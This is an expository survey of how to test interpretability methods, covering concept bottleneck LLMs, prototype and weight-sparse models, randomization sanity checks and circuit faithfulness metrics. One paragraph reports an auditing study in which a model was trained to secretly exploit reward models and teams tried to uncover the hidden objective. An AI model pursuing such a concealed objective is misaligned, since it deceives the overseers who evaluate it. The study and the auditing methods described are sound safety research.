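Language is a hard case for concept bottleneck models because no list of concepts covers it completely. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) presents two kinds of model, called CB-LLMs, the first of which classifies text. ChatGPT writes a list of concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews, and a smaller model scores how similar each training text is to each concept. The network learns to reproduce these scores, and a final layer adds them up with learned weights.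 On four datasets, the classifiers came within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary fine-tuned model and beat it on two.

That accuracy depends on a step called automatic concept correction. Before training, the researchers set a concept's score to zero whenever the text belongs to a different class from the concept. A positive review that complains about the price would therefore have a target of zero for "overpriced". The researchers present this as fixing wrong labels, and it raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points on average. But it also adds information about the correct class to the concept scores, so the network learns to detect something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review", even though the concept is still labeled "overpriced".

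One of their own experiments fits this reading. Removing "overpriced" from the model changed 2,726 restaurant reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79 percent of these reviews as suggesting overpricing. It may have misclassified the other 21 percent, or "overpriced" may have stood for general dissatisfaction in those reviews.

Sun and colleagues also tested what they call faithfulness by asking people to rate how well concepts matched the texts that activated them. The average rating was 4.1 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for a rival method. The ratings are useful evidence about the labels, but they can't show that the explanations are faithful, for the reasons Jacovi and Goldberg give.

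The second kind of CB-LLM generates text, and here the researchers had to give up the strict bottleneck. They added a layer of unlabeled neurons beside the concept layer, and both feed the next-token logits. To keep the model from bypassing the concept layer, they trained a classifier to detect the concepts in the unlabeled layer while training that layer to make the classifier fail. This made the concepts much more effective for controlling the output. When the researchers increased the activation for one of four news topics, such as sports, the model wrote about that topic 85 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent without the extra training.

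Four topic scores can push a sentence toward sports, but they can't determine its exact words. Those must depend almost entirely on the unlabeled layer, so good control over the concepts is compatible with very low coverage. The text also became less natural on three of the four datasets. On restaurant reviews, its perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts it, was 13.0, compared with 6.6 for the ordinary model. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B is a more ambitious attempt to build a language model on named concepts.

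### Prototypes

Prototype models explain a prediction by the input's resemblance to learned examples. For example, an image classifier might identify a bird because its head resembles one prototype and its wing another. At Guide Labs, Ley and Adebayo applied the idea to language models in *PRISM* (2025), and *Prototype Language Models* (2026) develops it further.

PRISM leaves most of the transformer unchanged and replaces its output step. The model compares the final hidden state $z$ with each of 16,384 prototypes, keeps the few most similar, and gives each a strength $\alpha_i$ that is never negative. If $p_i$ is a prototype and $W$ is the matrix that turns hidden states into logits, then

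$$\ell = Wr + \sum_i \alpha_i\, W p_i, \qquad r = z - \sum_i \alpha_i p_i$$

where $r$ is the residual, the part of the hidden state that the prototypes miss. Each prototype therefore contributes a definite amount to each token's logit, and a user can turn a prototype down without retraining the model.

The contributions always add up to the logit, but this guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Substituting the second equation into the first gives $\ell = Wz$, which is what an ordinary output layer computes. The contributions would still add up if the prototypes were random and the residual supplied nearly the whole logit, so a tester needs to know how large the residual is. PRISM's training penalizes large residuals and pulls prototypes toward the hidden states of real training text, but a tester still has to measure how well that worked.

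The link to training data also needs its own test. Guide Labs finds the training passages whose hidden states are closest to each prototype, then traces an output through the prototypes to those passages. This finds training text that the model represents in a similar way, but it doesn't establish that the model would have answered differently without that text, which a publisher in a copyright case might want to know. A bit more than half of the prototypes represent word endings, grammar and the like, so many traces will lead to passages that share a construction rather than a subject.

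Ley and Adebayo report that PRISM stays within 5 percent of ordinary models. At 1.6 billion weights, PRISM's loss was 2.837 and the ordinary model's was 2.724, a difference of 4 percent. But an ordinary model with only 774 million weights also had a lower loss than PRISM, at 2.784. Interpolating between the ordinary models suggests that one with about 500 million weights would have matched PRISM's loss, so the interpretable output layer reduced the model's effective size by roughly two thirds. The gap was smaller on a set of standard benchmarks, where PRISM averaged 44.7 percent, compared with 45.8 percent for the ordinary model of the same size and 44.4 percent for the 774-million-weight one.

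An explanation by resemblance also assumes that the model's measure of similarity matches human judgment. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this on ProtoPNet, a prototype model for images. They found that deliberately crafted changes to a picture, and even ordinary JPEG compression artifacts, could make the model match image parts to prototypes in ways that made no sense to people. PRISM faces the same problem because it measures similarity by the angle between vectors in its own hidden space. Researchers could test for this by having people predict, from a prototype's examples alone, which new passages will activate it.

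### Weight-sparse transformers

In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) removed most of a transformer's connections instead of adding readable units. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, and they kept fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron in such a model has only a few inputs and outputs, so a person can list them all. The construction guarantees this, but it doesn't guarantee that the neuron means anything.

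The models learned Python code, and the researchers studied 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that still performed well when every other component was frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

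The quotation-mark circuit has 12 components and 9 connections. Near the start of the network, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. That value determines which mark the model writes there.

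The best evidence that such a circuit is real comes from a different task. To decide whether a list is nested, one model detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far. The researchers reasoned that a very long list should dilute the average and cause the model to treat a nested list as a flat one. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a new failure in the unaltered model is a much harder test of an explanation than reproducing known answers.

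Other circuits may be less trustworthy. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the small circuits in models trained on simple stories, then tested the search method on a nonsense task: continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 components that was right more than 95 percent of the time, compared with about 10 components for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". Some components also had different roles in the circuit and in the full model. Drori set unused components to zero, whereas the OpenAI researchers replaced them with averages, which may be more faithful. Drori attributes these problems to the search method and doesn't conclude that sparse training is a mistake.

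Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights instead of circuits. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a rule for when that weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this recovered at least 75 percent of the weight's effect and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25 percent. On new text, 15 percent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a reliable rule, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two ordinary models. This is a large improvement, but 85 percent of the sparse model's nonzero weights still lack a reliable rule.

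Gao, Rajaram and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and they think frontier models are unlikely ever to be built this way. They also couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues described that as an open problem a year later.

Because of the cost, the OpenAI researchers tried using sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model beside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. In the sparse model, they changed the activation for a double quotation mark to resemble the one for a single mark, then translated that change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark. In a second task, the effect was in the right direction but weaker. The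 researchers call these results preliminary. As with a sparse autoencoder, any explanation of the ordinary model depends on how good the translation is.

### Sparse activations and hidden features

A model can also have ordinary weights but let only a few neurons be active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active for any token. A language model described each neuron, then used the description to predict whether the neuron was active in new passages. Its predictions were right 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss and 50 percent for guessing. The ordinary model needed only an eighth as many neurons to reach that loss.

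Researchers can also use models like this to test other methods, because they know exactly which units the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer, then matched each real neuron's output pattern to the closest learned feature. The average similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder, where 1 would mean a perfect match for every neuron.

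An earlier design shows why a strict limit on activity matters. In *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Anthropic replaced the cutoff in each MLP with

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1 and gives the largest numbers most of the total. SoLU therefore favors patterns concentrated in one neuron. In a layer of eight neurons, if one has the value 2 and the rest have 0, SoLU shrinks the 2 to about 1.0. If four have the value 1 and the rest have 0, a pattern of the same overall length, SoLU shrinks each 1 to about 0.18.

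Replacing a language model's usual activation function with the softmax linear unit (SoLU) made its neurons easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones that were 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding a normalization step after SoLU restored nearly all of the lost performance. In blind tests on 600 neurons from models of up to 50 billion weights, evaluators could quickly find a plausible meaning for 60 percent of the neurons in SoLU models, compared with 35 percent in ordinary ones.

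The normalization step was also the weak point. It rescales the whole list of activations to a standard size. A concentrated feature dominates the list when one is present, but otherwise the four activations of 0.18 are the largest ones left, and the rescaling makes them large again. The researchers suspected that this allowed the models to keep some features spread across many neurons. If so, those features had become harder to find than before, because they were now represented by small activations that an inspector would naturally ignore.

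The count of readable neurons would rise whether the remaining features disappeared or just moved, so it can't distinguish the two. In a concept bottleneck, information can likewise move into the decimal places of a concept score or into an unlabeled layer. A tester should therefore measure what the readable part leaves out, and be suspicious when a change makes a model easier to read with no loss of performance.

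### Should interpretable models replace explained black boxes?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for these designs in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong for some inputs, because an explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to the model. In her view, nobody should have to rely on such an explanation in decisions about bail or medical treatment if an interpretable model works as well.

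Rudin maintains that an interpretable model can often match the accuracy of a black box, at least for data organized into meaningful columns. For example, a few rules based on age, sex and the number of prior offenses predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and the larger this collection, called the Rashomon set, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. Ley and Adebayo use the same idea to argue that PRISM doesn't force a choice between accuracy and interpretability.

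The main reply is that this hasn't worked for images and language. Nobody has written a short set of rules that translates a paragraph or recognizes a warbler, and the designs that come closest to being fully readable are far too expensive or too small. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that user studies find people unwilling to give up much accuracy for interpretability. If a more accurate model finds more tumors in scans, insisting on a readable but less accurate one also harms patients.

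Both sides can be right about different problems. For a credit score with twenty inputs, a developer who chooses a black box should have to show what the extra complexity achieves. For language models, Rudin's alternative doesn't yet exist. PRISM's loss is far too high for it to count as equally good, and only its last step is readable. Rudin's objection to separate explanations also applies to part of these designs, because people or other models must still label the concepts, prototypes and neurons, and those labels can be wrong even when the arithmetic is exact.

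## Control experiments that expose empty explanations

Suppose a tool describes a network's features well enough for readers to predict when each one will be active, and the tool's owner offers this as proof that it has found what the network learned. A tester can check this claim by running the tool on a copy of the network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the descriptions of the copy's features work equally well, then good descriptions are not evidence that the tool has found what the real network learned.

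What to randomize depends on the claim. Randomizing the weights removes everything the network learned but keeps its architecture and input. Shuffling the labels and retraining removes only the link between the data and its labels. Randomizing weights takes seconds and retraining can take weeks, so a tester would start with the weights.

### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the best-known version of this control, for heatmaps meant to show which pixels influenced an image classifier's decision. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network that recognizes objects in photographs, with random ones in 17 steps, from the output end to the input. After each step they made new heatmaps of the same pictures and measured how closely these matched the originals. By the last step the network can't recognize anything,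 so a heatmap that depends on what it learned should look different.

Plain gradients changed a lot when layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back, gave nearly the same heatmap however many layers were random. Its heatmaps are attractive because they outline the object, but Adebayo and colleagues found them strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Someone who already believes that the network looked at a bird will take the bird's outline as confirmation.

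Integrated gradients were harder to score because the result depended on whether the heatmaps were displayed with their signs. The bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because the method multiplies each slope by a pixel's difference from the baseline, and the product still looks somewhat like the bird even when the slopes are random. But randomization scrambled the signs, so the old and new heatmaps stayed similar only if the signs were removed. Otherwise, their correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

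Adebayo later worked on Steerling-8B with Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, so it seems fair to apply the same kind of test to that model.

### What passing and failing mean

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that a saliency method can fail a sanity check because of the images used. When an image contains only a handwritten digit on a black background, heatmaps for a trained network and a random one may both correctly highlight the digit.

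They therefore built tasks in which the two networks should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one, so the method can respond to what a network has learned. With ordinary photographs, however, a user still couldn't tell from the heatmap whether the network had been trained.

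Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that passing a randomization check can be just as misleading. A program that ignores the network and draws random dots would pass easily, since two sets of random dots don't resemble each other. Gradients in ReLU networks are also rather noisy, which helps them do well on the check. Binder and colleagues then covered parts of the pictures and tested whether the classifier's output changed as the heatmaps implied. Guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients on this test, the reverse of their ranking by randomization.

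They also point out that randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers intact until the end. If those layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no random layer above them can make the lake affect the output, so a correct heatmap should assign it little relevance both before and after randomization. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have connections that skip layers. In ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes before and after randomizing a layer remained correlated, so an accurate explanation should have stayed partly the same.

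These objections are mostly about using the test to rank methods. A tester can address them by randomizing every layer, confirming that the network's output changed, and measuring the method's own noise. One way to measure the noise is to compare the method's heatmaps for two almost identical pictures, which would differ if the method only drew random dots.

The result also depends on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), heatmaps from before and after randomization had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means identical up to scale. But their top tenths of image patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity can easily be high for unrelated heatmaps when no value is negative. If every pixel in two such heatmaps is a random number between 0.5 and 1, their cosine is about 0.96. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), a method called SplitLRP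 scored about 1.00 for rank correlation and 0.99 for the similarity of local edges after the last three layers were randomized, but only 0.45 to 0.56 on SSIM, which compares small patches. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of the problems that Binder and colleagues found. A tester should choose the measures beforehand and report what each would give for unrelated heatmaps.

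*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the randomization checks necessary but not sufficient. They are clearly not sufficient, but passing them is necessary only if the tester has first shown that a correct explanation would have changed under the randomization.

### Random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the control on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each size, they trained autoencoders on the hidden states of the trained model, the model before training, and copies with random weights that matched the average and spread of the trained ones. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether marked tokens activated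 the feature.

The descriptions scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, especially at the larger sizes. Another control scored near chance. It kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so a token such as "papers" never started from the same list of numbers twice.

The noise control helps explain the result. A model with random weights still gives "papers" the same embedding every time, and the residual stream carries it forward. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "papers" even in an untrained model, and one did. The description "the word 'papers'" is accurate but isn't about anything the model learned.

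Heap and colleagues could separate the two kinds of model with a different measure, the entropy of the tokens that activate a feature:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples. A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, and some features had both high entropy and good descriptions. Entropy stayed lower in the random models. High entropy alone is weak evidence, since the noise control had the highest entropy.

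Heap and colleagues found that average description scores are weak evidence of learned computation in language models. They don't conclude that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models, and they cite work on chess-playing transformers where trained models gave much better results than random ones.

### Random parts in a trained dictionary

A tester can also randomize the explanation and leave the model unchanged. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with three restricted versions. In the first, the feature directions were random and fixed. In the second, training could change the directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the third, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, so the text that activated each feature was largely random,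 and training could adjust only the activation thresholds and the feature directions.

These are the results for one common design, on a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
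| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Guessing scores 0.5 on concept detection. The editing score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact, such as which country Paris is in, and how often it leaves other facts alone. Descriptions of the features scored 0.90 on average for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one with directions near random, and guessing would again score 0.5.

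No single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on every measure. The abstract reports that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders, at 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for detection and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, but the detection and editing figures come from different baselines. Over three training runs each, the trained version explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and was significantly better in 21 of 30 for detection and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs, the test may have been too weak to detect real differences in the remaining comparisons.

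The baselines also contain more learned structure than the word "random" suggests. When the directions are random but the encoder is trained, training still determines which text activates each feature, which is what the description score measures. When the encoder is random and the directions are trained, only about 30 percent of the features have descriptions that score above 0.7. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction. Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces that 0.6 to about 0.31. The editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681 and the detection score from 0.659 to 0.637, so even small learned adjustments seem to help a lot.

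Some of the apparent ties are uninformative for another reason, which is that no method scores much better than an edit that does nothing. Such an edit would score about 0.5, because it never changes the intended fact and always preserves the others. In a later layer of Gemma, the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.512 and the baselines scored between 0.491 and 0.509.

The remaining results still weaken a common kind of argument. Good descriptions, detection and editing are not enough to show that training found the model's own features, because dictionaries with large random parts can get close on each. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the measures rather than a verdict on autoencoders, and recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the same three baselines beside it. Training one autoencoder took them about 12 hours on a single graphics processor, so computing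 time is a poor reason to skip the baselines.

### Shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on digit images with shuffled labels. The networks memorized more than 95 percent of the random labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as though the network had learned what digits look like. If an explanation of a medical scan stays the same after the network is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

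For a model built on named concepts, the tester can shuffle the concept labels in the training data, so that the names no longer match the content and "sports" is assigned to random passages, then retrain a small copy. If the copy predicts as well as the original and routes as much of each prediction through its concepts, then neither the original's accuracy nor its reliance on the concepts is evidence that it used them as named.

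Another version of this control needs no training. The tester shuffles the descriptions among the features and has readers predict activations from the wrong ones. Suppose readers score 80 percent with the right descriptions. With the wrong ones, their score should fall to 50 percent. If they still score 70, they can partly infer the answers from something in the test passages. Replacing "tennis" with "golf" makes a stricter control than replacing it with "tax law". If readers score 78 percent with "golf", the feature may respond to sport in general, and the test gives little reason to prefer "tennis".

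### New random starts

Training starts from random numbers determined by a number called the seed. If the explanation changes with the seed, part of it comes from the method's starting point, not the model. That part can be large, as the unmatched features in Delisle and Tan's dictionaries showed.

The tester trains a second dictionary on the same model and counts a feature from the first as a survivor if its cosine similarity to its closest match in the second exceeds a threshold. Random dictionaries show how similar the closest matches can be by chance. With 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the size Korznikov and colleagues used for Gemma, the best match for a given direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.09. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, it is about 0.35. A threshold of 0.7 is safe in both cases. The tester should then have someone describe the matched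 features without seeing the first set of descriptions, because two similar directions can still get different labels.

A feature that appears in only one run isn't necessarily false, since a dictionary too small to capture everything in the model may find different parts of it each time. But researchers can't then present one run's list as the definitive set of concepts the model uses. Appearing in every run doesn't prove much by itself either, because an edge detector also gives the same answer on every run, and its output doesn't depend on the model.

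A model with built-in concepts has no separate dictionary to retrain, so testing a new seed requires training the whole model again. This is expensive with eight billion weights, and a tester may have to use smaller versions of the model instead.

### Several explanations of one network

Even when an explanation is stable and passes every causal test, a different explanation may pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could test every possible circuit. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true but not both, or by checking for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accepting either.

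The researchers found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of nine or fewer working parts. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions exactly as either algorithm predicted. They found 159 such places, including matches for both algorithms.

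When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but not to one. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't settle which interpretation was right either.

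XOR is an unusually permissive case because, apart from added noise, it has only four possible inputs, so many explanations fit them. A language model gives a tester far more inputs on which two explanations might disagree, but Méloux and colleagues are right that someone has to show the problem shrinks at scale. It has already come up in published work. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behavior. A third paper found both partly correct, but not comparable because of how each had run its experiments. The problem also affects replacement models such as transcoders because, as Šekrst and Geld note, comparing outputs can't distinguish two mechanisms that always produce the same output.

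Méloux and colleagues leave open the practical view that an explanation is good enough if it predicts and controls the model. Two explanations that lead to the same edit are equally useful to someone who wants to switch off a behavior. But if the model's owner claims "this is how the model decides", a second explanation that fits equally well is a counterexample to that claim. The tester should therefore try to build a rival explanation, find an input or an edit for which the two give different predictions, and try it on the model.

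### Networks with known answers

The controls so far can show that an explanation is empty, but not that it is correct. Researchers can test correctness only in a case where they already know the answer.

Korznikov and colleagues made artificial hidden states from 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and tried to recover the directions with four kinds of autoencoder. When every feature was equally common, three of the four explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, with one finding 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9 percent. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in real text, all four explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them the most common ones. Success at recovering known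 features can depend on the artificial data used, and TopK's advantage did not carry over to a real language model, where its handicapped versions were again competitive with the trained one.

Researchers can also test a method on a whole network whose workings they already know. Tracr, a tool from Google DeepMind, compiles a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer. If the program counts tokens, the researcher knows which component does the counting and can check whether a method finds it. These networks are much tidier than trained ones, since the compiler normally stores each variable separately. Failure on them is therefore strong evidence against a method, but a method that succeeds may still fail on a network that spreads its features over many neurons.

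Planted behaviors are closer to what an auditor faces. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to secretly exploit reward models. They gave it to four teams who didn't know what was wrong with it. Three teams found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and failed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later had an AI agent investigate a similar model.

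With only four teams, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 percent. Success also varied with the teams' access, so the result is weak evidence about which tool mattered. Real problems will probably be harder to find. The researchers had planted this one partly through documents that described it, which left text for the teams to find. A tendency that emerges gradually from ordinary training may have no such documents and no single cause. The teams also knew there was something to look for. An auditor of a real model doesn't know this, and so needs to know how often the method flags a harmless model. Future exercises should include some models with nothing planted, and investigators shouldn't know which they have.

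### Reading a score of 0.82 against 0.79

Suppose a company reports that readers who see only its feature descriptions can predict activations with a score of 0.82, where guessing gives 0.5. A tester takes 200 features from each of several runs and gets these results (the numbers are invented):

| Run | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.82 |
| Same architecture, random weights | 0.79 |
| Trained model, fresh noise as token embeddings | 0.52 |
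| Trained model, descriptions shuffled among features | 0.51 |

The last two rows show that the test can fail and that readers get their answers from the descriptions. The second row weakens the company's case, because the trained model beats guessing by 0.32 and the random one by 0.29. About 91 percent of the apparent success therefore requires no learning.

If individual features' scores typically vary by 0.10 around their average, the uncertainty in the remaining gap of 0.03 is about 0.01, so the two sets of features almost certainly differ. But this compares only one dictionary with another. If retraining a dictionary typically shifts its average by 0.02, the uncertainty is about 0.016 even with three dictionaries on each side, and a gap of 0.03 is less than twice that. The tester can conclude that these two dictionaries differ, but not yet that the method does better on trained models.

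The company can still truthfully say that its descriptions predict activations, but it cannot offer the 0.82 as evidence that they reveal what the model learned. The tester cannot conclude that the model learned nothing or that the descriptions are wrong, since an average can hide a minority of features that exist only in the trained model.

So the tester sorts the features by entropy. In the trained model, 60 of the 200 features have an entropy above 2, and their descriptions score 0.80. In the random model only 8 do, and their descriptions score 0.61. This would support the narrower claim that the method finds well-described features spanning several words in the trained model but rarely in the random one. But the tester thought of entropy only after seeing the averages, so they should repeat the comparison on new features from retrained dictionaries before anyone relies on it.

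## Measuring whether an explanation predicts the model and how much it leaves out

An explanation that passes the controls may still predict the model's behavior badly, or it may predict well but cover only a small part of what the model does. Accuracy and coverage are separate measurements, and both require experiments on the model itself.

### Predict, intervene, compare

The central test turns the agreement condition from Guide Labs' definition into an experiment. The tester writes down the change in output that the explanation implies for an edit, then runs the edited model and compares the actual change with the prediction. The prediction has to come first because almost any result looks reasonable to someone who has already seen it.

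Suppose that, according to an explanation, a group of neurons contributes 2.0 to the logit of "Paris", and the tester allows an error of 0.25. Removing the group should lower the logit by 2.0, but it falls by only 0.5. The error is 1.5, so the explanation fails on this edit. Someone with no explanation who predicted no change would have been closer, with an error of 0.5.

Self-repair may explain the missing 1.5. The tester can check this by removing the group again while holding later components at their normal values. If the logit now falls by 2.0, the explanation was right about the group's direct contribution but wrong about the total effect of removing it. That would be good enough if the owner claimed only to divide up the logit, but not if the owner claimed that users can switch the behavior off.

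An explanation can also score well by predicting very little. In their tests of explanations of game-playing programs, Kim and colleagues separate precision (how often an explanation's predictions come true) from generality (how much of the model's behavior it covers). Their faithfulness score measures precision, so an explanation that states a few obvious habits may be given easier tests than one that describes a whole strategy. To avoid this, the tester can draw some edits from a list written without looking at the explanation. If removing a component that the explanation leaves out changes the logit by 3, the explanation is missing a large effect.

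### Keeping the explained parts or removing them

The usual edits for testing a circuit are drastic. A sufficiency test replaces everything in the model except the circuit and checks whether the behavior remains. A necessity test removes only the circuit and checks whether the behavior disappears.

A circuit can pass the sufficiency test and fail the necessity test, or the reverse. Suppose two attention heads each supply the name of a country, and either is enough for the right answer. A circuit containing only one of them passes the sufficiency test, but removing it changes nothing because the other head still works. If the answer instead requires both heads, a circuit containing only one passes the necessity test but can't produce the answer alone. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls the first arrangement an OR gate and the second an AND gate. It proves that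 the smallest circuit that reproduces the behavior needs only one connection from each OR gate, so a search that rewards small circuits will tend to discard the redundant connections.

A tester can look for backup circuits by removing the original circuit and searching again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models and found almost nothing that could replace the original. This is decent evidence against a compact backup, but the same search method could miss a large, spread-out one.

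Another check removes the same parts from both the circuit and the full model, then compares the results. If the circuit is complete, their performance should drop by similar amounts. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) ran this check on a circuit for "off-by-one" addition, in which examples in the prompt teach the model that 3 + 3 is 7. The circuit's and the model's performance mostly changed similarly but didn't quite match, so the researchers called the circuit partially complete.

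A circuit can also be necessary for a task without being specific to it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models. Removing a task's circuit usually hurt performance on that task more than removing a random set of the same size and composition. But when the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit did nearly as much damage. The difference averaged 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one search method and 5.4 with another. Circuits made of single neurons were much more task-specific, but they varied from one example to the next. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4 percent of the circuit for any one example. Testing a claim such as "this circuit does addition" therefore requires comparing the circuit with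 other tasks' circuits as well as random ones.

### What to put in place of the missing part

A transformer has no natural "off" value for a component, so removing one means writing something in its place. The tester can use zeros, the component's average output over many inputs, or its output on a different input, which researchers call resampling. *Through the Looking Glass* tested one circuit with all three in a model the size of GPT-2 small:

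| Replacement | Circuit removed: prediction changes | Only circuit kept: prediction survives |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Average | 74% | 5% |
| Resampled | 75% | 3% |

The choice of replacement value barely affects the necessity result, but it changes sufficiency from 33 percent to 3 percent. Zeroing gives the higher figure here because most of what this model writes at a position lowers the score of the token it finally predicts. Zeroing everything outside the circuit also removes those negative contributions, so the model can predict the token more easily than it does when intact.

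The best-studied case is the circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary". Its discoverers reported that the circuit alone recovered 87 percent of the full model's logit gap between the right name and the wrong one. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) varied the details of that test. Scores were lower when activations outside the circuit were replaced with activations from another prompt than when they were replaced with an average over many prompts. Replacing individual connections instead of whole attention heads gave a median score well above 100 percent, which means that the circuit typically produced a larger gap than the full model.

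These disagreements are partly about what the circuit is supposed to explain. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves that information intact, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zeroing the connection removes the information and the model fails. Both results are correct, because resampling tests only which parts respond to differences between inputs, while zeroing also tests the parts that do the same thing every time. Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit has no definite score until someone specifies the replacement.

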